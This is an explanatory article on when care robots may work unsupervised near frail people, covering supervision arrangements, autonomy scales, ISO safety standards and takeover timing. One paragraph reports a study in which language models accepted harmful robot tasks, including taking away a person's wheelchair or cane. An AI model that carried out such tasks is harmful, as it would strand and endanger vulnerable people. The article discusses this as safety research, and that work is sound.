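# Supervised and Unsupervised Operation of Care Robots: When a Robot May Act Alone Near People

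## What care robots do and what it means to supervise them

A care robot does part of the work of looking after someone who is old, ill or disabled. Some only talk, reminding people to eat or take their tablets. Others carry supplies, fetch water, bring a spoon to a person's mouth or lift someone out of bed. The people nearby are often frail or confused, and many cannot step out of a robot's way or notice its mistakes. Whoever runs the robot therefore has to decide, for each task, whether it may work alone or only while a person supervises it.

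One such robot works in the apartment of Brenda and Brian Marquis in Durham, New Hampshire. Brian, who is 59, has dementia and has lived with a traumatic brain injury since a car crash in 2012. Brenda, who uses a motorised wheelchair, looks after him. The couple call the robot Robbie. It is a Stretch 4, a wheeled model that some people have likened to a coat rack (O'Brien, 2026, *The elderly and injured are using robots as home care support*). The Californian firm Hello Robot sells the Stretch 4 for nearly $30,000, and a University of New Hampshire laboratory runs the trial in the Marquis home.

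Who is watching Robbie depends on the task and the hour. Several times a day it rolls into the living room and asks whether Brian wants to exercise, and if he says yes, its screen plays a workout video. Brenda can watch if she is home, but the routine doesn't require it. Reminders about meals, water and medicine work similarly, except that someone can agree to take a tablet and then not take it. The university foresaw this at the start of the project. *UNH Awarded $2.8 Million to Develop Robots to Care for People*, the University of New Hampshire's grant announcement, describes a robot that would alert a remote caregiver after a few unanswered attempts. O'Brien does not mention such alerts in the Marquis home. The prompts to wash start only after Brian has gone into the bathroom, where he is presumably alone.

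The standard Stretch 4 also has a telescoping gripper that can pick up a water bottle and hold it out for a person to drink through a straw. O'Brien does not count this among Robbie's routines. The article's photograph, taken at a demonstration at the university in April, shows a robot bringing someone a drink while an engineer operates it in the background. Brenda now leaves her husband with Robbie when she goes out for groceries or mahjong, which seems tolerable mainly because all the robot does in those hours is talk.

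### Five kinds of work

Talking is the least risky thing a care robot does. *Co-STAR* (2026) describes a robot that led people with dementia through mental exercises in nine homes for a week, with nobody supervising. They completed 31 sessions, and six of the nine households reached the usual benchmark of two a week. Technical faults often interfered, more than lack of motivation did. If a session fails to start, someone misses an afternoon's practice, but a wrong medicine reminder could do more harm.

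Delivery robots move medicines, meals or linen through a building. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes*, judge that these robots pose minimal safety risks because they interact little with patients directly. That is plausible in a storeroom but less so in a corridor, because the same review lists walkers, wheelchairs, hoists and oxygen stands as sources of trips and collisions in care homes.

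A robot that fetches objects also needs an arm. It has to find the right object, grip it, and release it at the right moment to a person whose hands may shake. A feeding robot brings food to the person's mouth, where a badly aimed movement can cause injury and food can enter the airway. Robots that lift, turn or wash a person are in contact with the person's body throughout the task. Even stopping these robots can be dangerous, because someone who is halfway out of bed cannot stay there.

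Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues sort the field differently. They group feeding arms, smart wheelchairs and exoskeletons as "assistive robots" and put teleoperated robots in a separate class. That class is awkward for decisions about supervision, because teleoperation is a way of running a robot, and most robots can run in more than one way. A carer might steer a robot by hand through a crowded dining room and let it drive itself back at night.

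### Four ways to run the same robot

The supervisor is the person who watches the robot or answers its calls and can stop or redirect it. There are four arrangements, which differ in who moves the robot and what the supervisor has agreed to do while it works.

| Arrangement | What it means | Bringing a drink |
|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | A person at a distance moves the robot directly. | An employee in another building steers the robot to the kitchen by camera, closes the gripper on the bottle and drives it to the armchair. |
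| Continuous supervision | The robot does the task itself while a supervisor watches throughout and can intervene. | The robot drives and grips by itself. A carer keeps her eyes on it, with the stop button in reach, until the person has finished drinking. |
| On-call supervision | The robot works unwatched, and a supervisor responds when an alert comes. | The carer is busy down the hall. Her phone rings if the robot drops the bottle or the person does not take it. |
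| Unsupervised operation | The robot does the task with nobody assigned to watch it or to respond in time to prevent harm. | The person asks, the robot brings the bottle, and nobody else hears of it until the evening. |

Dementia researchers have used teleoperation for similar tasks. The scoping review *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people* covers three studies of a robot that helped older people with dementia carry out everyday activities such as making a cup of tea. A teleoperator monitored the whole interaction and started the conversation.

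The line between on-call supervision and unsupervised operation depends on the words "in time". Suppose Brenda is playing mahjong when she gets a message from Robbie. If Brian has missed a tablet, she can ring him or go home, so she is supervising on call. If he has fallen over the robot's base, the message reaches her after the injury, so the robot was unsupervised with respect to falls. The same robot can therefore be under both arrangements at once, for different dangers. Someone who is merely in the building, such as a relative asleep upstairs, is not supervising either, because they have not undertaken to watch the robot.

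### Who runs the robot and who watches it

In care, it is more useful to call the person or organisation responsible for running the robot at a site, such as a care home or a home-care provider, the operator, although engineers often use that word for the person at the joystick. The operator decides which tasks the robot does and who supervises it. In a care home, the management is the operator and a care worker on shift is the supervisor. In the Marquis apartment, the university laboratory comes closest to being the operator, and Brenda supervises while she is there. A family that bought a Stretch would be both operator and supervisor, and nobody else would be in a position to question its choices.

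A carer in the room can supervise the robot and sees more than any camera does, but usually has other work to do. A remote employee of the care provider or the manufacturer can watch through the robot's sensors. In private homes, relatives often end up supervising, and Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues note that they tend to handle setup and troubleshooting too. In their comparison, care homes have staff on site, scheduled rounds and a defined process for escalating problems, while private homes have no formal staff and often long gaps between visits. A robot that depends on calling a person for help may therefore work in a care home but have nobody to call in a private home.

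The care recipient can supervise too. In *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces*, a study from January 2026, people used an eye tracker and brain signals to direct robots in a kitchen. They steered the robot and chose each action at the lowest setting, while at the highest they only picked a food or drink and the robot did the rest. Someone who is physically weak but mentally clear may be the best supervisor available, because they have a strong reason to pay attention. But Brian Marquis, who told O'Brien that he cannot remember to wash his face, would struggle to notice a missed reminder.

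### Why one level of autonomy misleads

Descriptions of robots often state a level of autonomy instead of these arrangements. The practice goes back to Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a review of how people remotely control underwater vehicles and mechanical arms. *Ethics of Autonomous Collective Decision-Making* summarises their ten-level scale. The machine does only what a person requires of it at the bottom, offers the person a range of options further up, and makes all the decisions at the top.

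The middle levels of such a scale matter most near a bed. *Human–Robot Interaction in Agriculture*, a review that uses a similar ten-level scale, describes two of them. At level 4, the robot proposes an action and the human is free to choose otherwise. At level 6, the robot goes ahead unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time. A person who is asleep or slow to answer therefore loses control at level 6 but not at level 4.

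Beer, Fisk and Rogers applied the idea to robots that interact with people in *Toward a Framework for Levels of Robot Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction* (2014). They define a robot's autonomy as the extent to which it can sense its surroundings, plan and act towards a goal without outside control. Their ten levels run from manual operation to full autonomy. Mirsky (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* that the scale mainly describes how the human and robot divide the sensing, planning and acting. The scale therefore partly reflects how much work the person does. A teleoperated robot needs a person for the entire task, while a delivery robot can do without one between orders, as *Workers expect basic social skills but limited autonomy from future robots* observes.

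A single number can't adequately describe a robot's autonomy, because the robot may depend on a person for one task and do another by itself. Autonomy also varies within a task. *Human–Robot Interaction in Agriculture* follows an older analysis by Parasuraman and colleagues that splits any task into acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting, each of which engineers can automate to a different degree. In the drink example, sensors may detect without help that a man has drunk nothing since noon, and software may work out that he should drink. The robot may then have to ask him before it fetches anything, drive to the kitchen alone, and wait for a carer's approval before it brings the straw to his lips. An average across these steps would fall somewhere in the middle and would not show which step carries the risk of choking.

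For medicine, *Toward Autonomous Clinics* calls for separate descriptions of what the robot can sense, plan and do; what the AI may recommend; how far the workflow runs without human input; and which human approves risky actions and stays accountable. *Autonomy in socially assistive robotics*, a 2025 systematic review, also examines robots function by function.

People do not always want a high level of automation. In *Levels of automation in a robot assistant for elder care* (Gutman, 2021), 21 people aged 70 to 86 cleared a table with a robot arm that ran at three levels of automation. Across this and an earlier table-setting experiment, the older adults liked help best when they still had a part in the task. Students who had other work to do at the same time preferred more automation.

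The scales describe how a machine and a person divide a task. They also leave open whether anyone has the job of watching, and refining them would not change that. A simple timer that plays a recorded reminder runs unsupervised in thousands of kitchens, while a far more capable robot that lifts people may never lift anyone without a nurse beside it.

### The work behind an autonomous robot

Even an accurate description of a care robot can leave out the people who keep it running. *Placing a Robot* (Ramirez-Nethersole and two colleagues, 2026) follows a robot called Temi through its first seven weeks in a nursing home near Barcelona, from April to June 2023. Temi has wheels, a touchscreen and no arms, and its makers design it to move about and converse autonomously. The thirty residents who took part were all women from the sections for people in better health. Temi was meant to announce meals,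 chat, read out news and weather, and help with the music session.

Two roboticists spent most of an afternoon mapping the dining hall and marking where the robot, Temi, could move freely. After that, the tables and chairs had to stay where they were, since even small changes could throw off its navigation. Residents' fixed seats and hours made this easier. The roboticists came back only twice. Between visits, one caregiver remotely wrote what the robot said during conversations, dealt with frequent glitches, and rephrased residents' questions so that it could respond. When the staff were busy, the robot did nothing for long stretches. The organiser of the music session normally held residents' hands, but when Temi was there she had to stay beside it and work the controls, so the home stopped using it in the session.

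One morning the caregiver switched Temi on and left the room to see what would happen. Within minutes a colleague called her on the walkie-talkie to come and turn it off, "because it had gone mad". The robot had started following someone around and was not responding to commands. Staff noticed the problem but still relied on the one person who usually handled the robot to stop it. By the end, Temi was switched off at the back of the hall most of the time.

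Ramirez-Nethersole concludes that the robot was never autonomous by itself, and that any autonomy came from the robot, the room and the staff together. The study covers one robot in one home, does not claim to generalise, and relies on fieldwork that is three years old. Newer machines may well need less support. In *UNH's Dementia Care Robot Helping Participants Stay Independent at Home* (2026), the University of New Hampshire claims that its system runs on its own and needs no daily maintenance, but this is a developer's account of its own robot. Ten months earlier, Sanborn's *UNH’s Dementia Care Robot Project Enters Home Testing* (2025) quoted one team member calling the robots "fully autonomous" and another describing a research prototype that graduate students maintain. Both can be true, because a robot that needs no daily attention still needs someone to repair it when it breaks. An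 operator who counts only the hours in which the robot moves by itself will miss the time spent on repairs.

### How many there are

Care robots for the home are still rare. The International Federation of Robotics' *Executive Summary World Robotics 2025* (2025) reports 536 sales in 2024, out of close to 20.1 million consumer robots, or about one in 37,500. Nearly all the rest did domestic chores.

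Robots for professional use sell in much larger numbers. The International Federation of Robotics (2026) reported in September 2026 that almost 250,000 were shipped in 2025, a rise of 24%. *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), the full announcement on LiveNews.co.nz, lists 117,500 of these under transport and logistics, a category that covers far more than care. The figures come from a sample of 238 suppliers, and the federation strongly discourages comparing one year's report with another's. The sales figures also don't show how many of the robots work with a person watching.

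According to the federation's announcement, suppliers sold about 7,000 full-size humanoid robots in 2025, and most current applications are specialised and often still require teleoperation. A humanoid that seems to be tidying a room by itself may be controlled by a person elsewhere who can see the room.

### What the decision rests on

Five criteria help an operator choose among the four arrangements. The first is how narrow the robot's purpose is, since a robot that only brings sealed bottles along one corridor can do harm in fewer ways than one that accepts any spoken request. The second is whether a person can take over in time. Takeover is the transfer of control from the first sign of trouble to an effective human action, and it must be shorter than the time to harm, which is the interval between the start of a fault and the injury it would cause. The third is the quality of supervision,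 because a supervisor within reach of the stop button may not be watching. The fourth is whether the operator can explain the robot's major failure modes, which are the specific ways it can go wrong, with the trigger, signs and consequence of each. The fifth is operating evidence from the task in question, because a year of punctual reminders does not show that the same robot can safely handle a cup of hot tea.

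## How narrow the robot's purpose must be

A robot's purpose can be much narrower than its abilities. The Stretch 4 has an arm that can hold out a drink, but its routines in the Marquis apartment consist of talking. The operator narrows the purpose by setting operating limits, which are the tasks, places, people and conditions for which someone has assessed the robot.

These limits set what the robot may do, where, near whom, and under what conditions. A robot can be narrow in one respect and wide in another. A humanoid that folds, stacks and carries in a locked laundry room does many tasks, but in one place and with no residents nearby. A reminder robot on wheels does only one task, but it may do it with anyone it meets. If it tells the wrong resident to take her tablets, she may take a second dose, so the most important limit for this robot is on which people it may operate near.

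### The limits of a meal carrier

Suppose a care home buys a wheeled cabinet that carries meals along a corridor. Its operating limits would fit on one page. The figures below are invented, but a real home would need figures of the same kind.

| Limit | What the home allows | Who or what notices a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Carrying closed trays, up to 20 kg, at a slow walking pace. Staff load and unload. No medicines, and no handing anything to residents. | A scale detects overloading and a sensor detects an open door. Only staff would notice tablets among the trays. |
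| Places | The level ground-floor corridor between kitchen and dining room, at least 1.8 m wide. No lifts, no bedrooms. | The robot compares its position with its map and stops at the edge. |
| People | Staff, visitors, and residents who can notice the robot and step aside. Nobody from the dementia unit. | The robot cannot tell. Staff keep the unit's door shut during deliveries, and a nurse reviews each month who uses the corridor. |
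| Conditions | Mealtimes only, with the lights on, the floor dry, the network working and no hoist in the way. Never during a fire alarm. | The robot can check the clock, the network and the alarm. A cleaner who mops the floor has to put it on hold. |

Engineers can build some of these limits into the machine. In its safety standard for personal care robots, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2014) calls them software limits. It says they can restrict the robot's space, speed or force, and that special markers on floors and walls can also confine it.

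The limit on people is much harder to build into the carrier. Its sensors may detect a woman ahead, but they can't detect that she has forgotten what the machine is. In practice, the home enforces this limit with doors and timetables, so a single door left open can defeat it.

### What a narrow purpose makes possible

Someone who has the page of limits can write a complete list of hazards. The meal carrier can bump into people, trap a hand or foot, trip someone, spill hot food, block an exit or bring the wrong meal. A careful person might add a few more in an afternoon.

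A robot that accepts any household request is harder to check for hazards than the meal carrier. If it can do ten things to 30 kinds of object, in eight rooms, near four kinds of people, there are 9,600 combinations, not counting conditions such as lighting. The meal carrier has only four, because it does one thing with one load in one corridor, near the same four kinds of people. Most of the 9,600 are harmless or absurd, but somebody has to find the dangerous ones, such as spraying a table with cleaner while a person is eating at it.

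Narrow limits also make tests a better guide to how a robot will perform in use. If the carrier has made several hundred trips down its corridor at lunchtime, the next trip will probably resemble them. A general household robot that has run several hundred errands has done only a small sample of what people might ask of it, so the next request may be new.

Stated limits help supervision most directly by letting a robot detect when it has left them. A carrier that detects it is off its map can stop and call someone. A robot allowed to go anywhere has no limits to leave, so it cannot use this check to decide when to call.

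A robot with a narrow purpose can still be dangerous. One that only lifts people out of bed, for example, can drop someone. But a narrow purpose lets the operator find out what the dangers are and then judge whether the robot should work alone.

The right-hand column of the table gives a workable test of whether the robot's purpose is narrow enough. For every limit, the operator should be able to name the person or sensor that would notice a breach. If no person or sensor would notice, and crossing the limit could injure someone, a supervisor has to be watching.

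### Intended use and foreseeable misuse

ISO 13482, the ISO standard for these robots, follows the same idea. The edition in force, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), covers three types of robot: mobile servants that fetch things or give information, physical assistants such as exoskeletons, and carriers that transport people. It does not cover industrial robots or medical devices.

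The standard that applies to a robot depends on its purpose, even when the hardware is identical. ISO (2019), in its guidelines on applying ISO 13482, gives the example of a wearable robot, which is a medical robot if it compensates for a patient's disability but a physical assistant under ISO 13482 if a medical worker wears it to help move a patient. The guidelines classify a machine that itself transfers a patient between bed and wheelchair as medical, so one of the most dangerous jobs in care falls outside the care-robot standard. A mobile robot that serves food and also dispenses medication normally belongs to both categories, so its manufacturer should consider both sets of standards. The ban on tablets in the meal carrier's limits therefore both prevents mix-ups and keeps the machine in a simpler category.

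The manufacturer states the robot's intended use and then has to work out how people will predictably depart from it, which ISO calls reasonably foreseeable misuse. It first tries to eliminate that misuse through design. Any misuse that remains helps determine the robot's intended uses and their limits.

One obvious misuse of the meal carrier is an unsteady resident holding on to it like a walking frame. The manufacturer could shape the top so that there is nothing to grip. It could also make the robot stop when it detects a sideways pull, though a sudden stop might make the resident fall. A warning label would do little for someone with dementia. If neither design change works, the remaining option is to keep the carrier out of corridors where unsteady residents walk alone.

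When manufacturers list hazards, ISO also requires them to consider how uncertain the robot's autonomous decisions are, what could happen if those decisions are wrong, and how users differ in knowledge, experience and physical condition. *Personal care robots*, a consumer brochure from the British standards body BSI, includes wrong decisions by the robot in the same list of risks as battery charging and falling over.

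Intended use also affects who is responsible for an accident. The ISO guidelines assume that the manufacturer is fully responsible for what the robot does autonomously, and that the user is not responsible as long as they use the robot as intended. If someone alters the software beyond the specified limits, for instance to give a non-medical robot a medical task, whoever is responsible for the alteration must carry out a new risk assessment. Responsibility is less clear when a care home gives its robot a new job without changing the software, but the guidelines no longer place it all on the manufacturer.

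This approach has a weakness, particularly for frail people. The 2014 edition states that no comprehensive, internationally recognised data exist on how hard an impact must be to cause pain or injury. It also tells manufacturers to check whether figures taken from certain other standards, including one on how fast people approach machines, suit elderly people and children. A manufacturer can therefore follow the standard faithfully and still have to estimate how badly a collision would injure an 88-year-old's hip.

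### What the revision changes

ISO has been revising the standard. In June 2026, its project page for *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* listed the new edition as a final draft awaiting approval. In early August, the catalogue of Serbia's standards institute still showed ISO's 2014 edition as the published one. The testing company Intertek already advertises a webinar on "EN ISO 13482:2026" in *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, but this is weak evidence that the new edition has been published. The freely available text is part of the 2024 draft, which the committee may have changed since.

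The most visible change in that draft, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), is its wider scope. The 2014 edition concentrates on robots that improve people's quality of life through personal care. The draft covers service robots in personal and professional use, whether they are stationary, mobile or wearable. It drops the clauses on robots that carry people and adds clauses on cybersecurity and robots that use lifts. It also applies to a robot with several intended uses if only one of them is in scope. This suits care, where the same robot may deliver linen and chat to residents. The wider scope does not loosen the limits on any particular robot, because the manufacturer still has to assess each use.

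The clause on the robot's own decisions has stayed about the same length. The contents list in ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2014) gives its title as "Hazards due to incorrect autonomous decisions and actions". The draft of the new edition shortens this to "Autonomous decisions and actions" and divides the clause into safe design, protective measures, information for users, and verification. In its 2019 guidelines, ISO predicted that the clause would probably grow as robots became more autonomous. Going by the page numbers, it takes up about one page in both the 2014 edition and the draft, which runs to more than 120 pages. That seems too little for a robot that has to decide what a mumbled request meant, though it may be plenty for one that only chooses between waiting for an obstacle and driving round it.

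Both editions also distinguish operating modes. Under the 2014 definition, a robot in autonomous mode carries out its mission without direct human intervention. In semi-autonomous mode, a person partly intervenes, and in manual mode, a person operates the robot directly, for example with a joystick. The draft has a separate heading for maintenance. Like the autonomy scales, these modes don't specify whether anyone is watching the robot.

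The method for rating hazards in ISO's draft *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* is the part most useful for deciding about supervision. The draft's contents list has headings for determining the severity of a harm, its probability, and the possibility of avoiding it. These ratings help determine how reliable the robot's safety functions must be. If a hazard is rated badly, for example, the circuit that stops the wheels must be less likely to fail.

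A meal carrier that cuts a corner too closely might bruise a kitchen assistant's shin, but she can usually step out of the way. The same fault in the same corridor might break the hip of a resident with brittle bones who is leaning on a frame and can't move aside quickly. Her injury would be more severe, and she is less able to avoid it. So when a home lets frailer residents into the corridor, it invalidates the rating that the manufacturer made for a less frail group. Staff may not notice, because the robot itself hasn't changed.

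### Lee's criticism

Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute in South Korea, thinks the revision avoids the hardest problem. In IEEE Spectrum's interview *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), he argues that safety in a home depends on how the robot and the people affect each other. The robot changes what a person does, which changes what the robot perceives and does next. If a resident falls while hurrying out of the meal carrier's way, she is hurt without the robot touching her, so a limit on collision force would not have protected her.

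The interview's introduction goes further and describes the revision as setting no limits, proposing no test methods and having no means of enforcement. That is hard to reconcile with the 2024 draft as a whole, which has a binding annex of performance requirements for safety functions and headings for verification under most of its hazards. Enforcement is normally left to the law, and the draft has annexes that relate it to the European Union's machinery rules. Lee himself makes a narrower and stronger claim, that binding criteria and test methods are missing for hazards that arise from the relationship between person and robot. Those are the hazards that matter most with confused residents.

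Lee also asks whose way of walking and whose idea of acceptable risk should set the baseline. He says the working groups that write the standard do not systematically represent the people most affected by home robots, particularly older adults. The complaint is practical as well as political, because someone has to decide what "possible to avoid" means in the hazard rating, and a 40-year-old engineer may overestimate how quickly people can get out of the way.

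Lee is sceptical of making home humanoids safe by defining their operating limits more narrowly. He argues that a humanoid for the home is only worth having if it works in uncontrolled surroundings, where children, pets, clutter and visitors are normal. He doesn't really consider a robot a domestic humanoid if it is safe only in standard rooms with healthy adults.

He is probably right about what buyers of such a machine want, but an operator can't learn much from that about whether the machine may work alone. If its usefulness depends on having no firm limits, nobody can list its hazards or test it representatively, and the sensible response is to supervise it. Unlike a humanoid manufacturer, a care home can also choose to buy the cabinet on wheels instead.

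### Robots that accept any request

Humanoids are the clearest case of a robot without a fixed purpose. Prather and Keller (2025) collected data on more than 160 humanoid models from over 120 companies for *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, written for a study group at the engineering association IEEE. They describe humanoids as generalists that will work among untrained people in places not designed for automation. They think existing standards have gaps in classifying humanoids and their level of risk, testing their stability, and guiding their interactions with different kinds of people.

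A walking humanoid balances actively, so it can fall over when something fails, whatever its task. The average model in the IEEE study is 163 cm tall and weighs 66 kg, and a robot that heavy could trap a toddler or an elderly person under it, according to the study. If it topples stiffly, it would reach about 1.6 metres across the floor, nearly the full width of the meal carrier's corridor. Restricting the robot to carrying trays would remove some hazards, but it could still fall on anyone walking past, so the only limit that would help is keeping everyone out of the corridor.

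An international standard is being developed for robots that need power to stay upright. Carole Franklin of the American automation association A3 expects it to be published around May 2028, according to ZDNet Korea's early 2026 report *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다*. She places humanoids on the boundary between industrial and service robots, but the new standard is for industrial machines, so it won't determine what a humanoid may do in a bedroom.

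Touch is a further difficulty. Mobile robots in warehouses stay safe largely by keeping their distance and stopping when a person comes too close. That doesn't work for a humanoid, a speaker points out in Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion*, because its main value lies in touching things. The IEEE study predicts that future models will hold people, for example to help an elderly person out of bed, and notes that the current standard for robots that work next to humans doesn't cover this.

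The limit on actions is the hardest one to write for these robots. Many of them run on a learned controller, which is software trained from data, such as a model that turns images and spoken instructions into movements. Engineers of a conventional robot can remove actions from a list, but a learned controller may have no complete list of actions. An operator can restrict which instructions the robot accepts, but an instruction such as "tidy the room" covers many movements, including some the robot should not make.

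A robot's movement can be slow and gentle and still harm someone because of what it accomplishes. For *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2025), Hundt and colleagues gave language models written descriptions of robot tasks, many of them harmful, and asked whether the tasks were acceptable and feasible. The tasks that models accepted included taking away a person's mobility aid, such as a wheelchair or cane. Someone who can't get around without the aid would be stranded and might fall trying to get it back.

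The study tested models without a physical robot or the safeguards a product might have, and newer models may do better. But deciding whether to move a mobility aid is hard for any model, because moving one is often the right thing to do. Carers park walking frames against the wall at mealtimes so that nobody trips over them. Whether this helps or harms the owner depends on whether they are about to stand up, who asked for the frame to be moved, and whether anyone will bring it back. The meal carrier does not need to make this judgment because it has no arm to move a frame with.

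*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, presents ASIMOV-2.0, a benchmark meant to measure this kind of understanding. The researchers started with accounts of real injuries and the physical constraints of particular robots, such as how much an arm can lift. They used generative models to turn this material into realistic images and into videos in which a safe situation becomes unsafe. They then asked AI models to recognise the danger, reason about it, and indicate when to intervene.

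Such a test is useful for rejecting models, since one that fails to recognise that a cup is too hot to hand over shouldn't control an arm near anybody. Passing is weaker evidence of safety, because recognising a hazard in a video is easier than avoiding it while moving, when a hand may block the camera or a person may suddenly lean forward. The scenes also come from recorded accidents. Few people have yet had an accident with a home robot that misunderstood them, so the test probably under-represents the injuries peculiar to such robots.

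Broader research on humanoid safety has a similar slant. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies from 2021 to 2025 and found that most dealt with physical safety, such as avoiding collisions. Fewer addressed cybersecurity, standards, or social and ethical questions.

### Does a broader robot cope better with surprises?

A serious argument against narrow robots is that care is full of surprises. Suppose the meal carrier comes round a corner and finds a man lying on the floor. It detects only an obstacle, so it waits, then perhaps looks for a way past. A more capable robot might recognise that he has fallen, ask if he is hurt, call a nurse and stay with him. On this view, a narrow robot is safe only in the situations it was designed for, and a care home will present it with others.

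The argument is right about perception, since a robot that understands more of what it sees will notice more of the situations it was not meant for. It could tell a fallen man from a laundry bag, which the carrier may not be able to do. It might even detect that the person in the corridor is confused, which would help with the limit that is hardest to enforce.

An operator can let a robot recognise a wide range of situations while limiting it to a short list of permitted responses, such as stopping, backing away, speaking and calling for help, each of which can be tested in advance. A robot that recognises a fall and calls a nurse gives the person who fell most of what they need. If it tries to pick them up instead, it may injure them further if their hip is broken, and it would be improvising when a mistake could do the most harm.

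In some cases, limiting a robot to a short list of responses means losing a chance to help. If a person who lives alone is choking, calling for help may take too long, and a robot able to do something physical might save them. But an operator who wants the robot to deal with choking should treat it as a separate task, with its own hazards and tests, and not rely on the robot having a general ability to help. Until there is evidence that the robot can do this task, a person in the room at mealtimes is better protection for someone at high risk of choking.

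Narrow robots also have practical drawbacks. The building has to suit them, as when Temi needed its tables to stay in the same place. A home with five single-purpose robots has five sets of limits to keep up to date, and staff who are short of time may prefer a single versatile robot with one page of vague instructions.

### How the limits give way

Operating limits describe a care home as it was when they were written, and the home changes afterwards. Moved furniture is the easy case, because when somebody leaves a linen trolley in the corridor or turns a table round, the robot's sensor readings no longer match its map, and a well-designed robot stops or calls for help. But if the robot calls three times every lunchtime about chairs, someone will eventually switch off the alert or widen the limit without assessing the change.

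A resident's decline is harder to catch because it is gradual and the robot has no sensor for it. A man who stepped aside easily in March may be using a frame by August and be unsure in October what the cabinet is, while his entry on the list of people who use the corridor stays the same. The nurses know he has changed, but they record it in his care plan, which whoever looks after the robot may never read. Whenever staff update a resident's mobility or memory assessment, someone should ask whether he still fits the limits of each robot he meets.

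Staff also find new uses for the robot, usually for good reasons. The carrier is already going to the dining room, so a care worker puts a bag of laundry on top, and the bag blocks a sensor. Another sends a resident's medication along with the soup, which is a medical use that nobody assessed. These are foreseeable misuses in ISO's sense, and a manufacturer should have anticipated them. If staff keep putting laundry on the robot, they probably need a laundry robot, and it is better for the home to assess that use than to keep forbidding it.

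A software update can change the robot without anyone in the building doing anything. If the update adds a function, the operator can leave that function off until somebody has assessed it. With a learned controller, an update can also change how the robot performs an old task. For example, when told to bring water, the robot might now extend its arm from the resident's left, where she has had no vision since her stroke. The page of limits is still accurate, but the tests behind it were done before the robot's behavior changed, so the operator needs to test the robot again before it works alone.

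## Whether a person can take over in time

When the meal carrier strays off its map, it stops and calls someone, and a delay in their arrival matters little. Other faults leave less time to step in. If the carrier snags the leg of a resident's walking frame and keeps driving, the resident may lose his balance within two seconds, so a carer who stops the robot after three seconds is too late to keep him on his feet.

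Takeover has six steps, and their times add up:

*takeover time = detect the fault + alert the supervisor + gain their attention + understand the scene + send the command + stop the robot*

The total time for a person to take over, including any delay before a sensor or person notices the fault, must be shorter than the time to harm. The figures below are invented, but an operator could measure each one.

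| Step | Carer walking beside the robot | Carer washing someone down the hall |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the fault | 0.5 s (she sees the frame move) | 1 s (the motors register extra load) |
| Alert the supervisor | 0 s | 2 s (her phone rings) |
| Gain attention | 0 s (she is already watching) | 8 s (she makes the other resident safe) |
| Understand the scene | 1 s | 6 s (she opens the camera picture) |
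| Send the command | 0.5 s (stop button) | 2 s (stop button on the phone) |
| Stop the robot | 0.3 s | 0.5 s |
| **Total** | **2.3 s** | **19.5 s** |

The carer beside the robot responds more than eight times as fast as the other carer but is still 0.3 s too late. The other carer spends most of her response time making sure one resident is safe to leave and working out what a picture of another shows, so a faster network would save her almost no time. Her total also includes only the time needed to stop the robot. If somebody has to free the frame by hand, a 30-metre walk at a brisk 1.5 m/s adds another 20 s.

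A robot can stop much sooner when no person has to react first. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, drew up a time budget for a small humanoid that moves cubes around a Siemens test cell. They measured some of the steps and took the others from the equipment's data sheet and settings. A light curtain detects anyone who enters, a safety controller registers the signal, and the robot receives a wireless command to stand still. These steps normally take at most about 0.12 s. The robot then needs between 0.3 and 1.0 s to reach a balanced halt, for a total of up to about 1.1 s. The total would be closer to 1.3 s if the wireless message took as long as the system allows before it treats the connection as lost.

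### How long until someone gets hurt

The times to harm in this table are rough estimates, ranging from half a second to several hours. The times for the collision and the toppling robot come from simple mechanics, while the last three depend heavily on the person.

| Hazard | When the clock starts | Rough time to harm |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | A robot at 0.5 m/s and a person at 1.6 m/s are 1 m apart and approaching each other | 0.5 s |
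| Pinched arm | A gripper or joint begins to close on the arm | Under 1 s |
| Toppling humanoid | The robot leans 10 degrees and cannot recover | 1 s |
| Choking during feeding | Food completely blocks the airway | A few minutes |
| Missed medicine | The dose is due | Often hours, but much less for some drugs |
| Undetected fall | The person is on the floor and cannot get up | About an hour, or minutes if they are bleeding badly |

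The starting conditions matter as much as the type of hazard. If the person in the first row stands still, the robot needs 2 s to cover the metre. The toppling time is for a rigid robot with evenly distributed weight and a height of 163 cm, the average in the IEEE study of humanoids. It covers the whole fall to the floor, so the robot would hit someone standing next to it sooner. A late cholesterol tablet rarely matters the same day, but a late dose of insulin or of a Parkinson's drug can matter within the hour.

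A fall may break a hip in under a second, and calling for help cannot undo the break. Lying on the floor afterwards does further damage, through cold, thirst and pressure on the skin and muscles, but a person who arrives within the hour can prevent much of it.

### How far apart a robot and a person must be

For robots that move near workers, engineers convert these times into a distance. The protective separation distance, as COVR's *Test 3D Safety Sensors in Speed and Separation Monitoring Cobot Applications* defines it, is the shortest permissible distance between any dangerous moving part of the robot and any person. If someone comes closer, the robot must stop. The formula is:

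*S = v_h × (T_r + T_s) + v_r × T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r*

Here v_h is the person's speed, v_r is the robot's speed, T_r is the time the robot takes to react, and T_s is the time it takes to stop. The first term is how far the person walks while the robot reacts and stops. The second is how far the robot travels before it starts to brake, and S_s is its braking distance. The other three are margins: C for how far a body part can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it, Z_d for error in locating the person, and Z_r for error in locating the robot.

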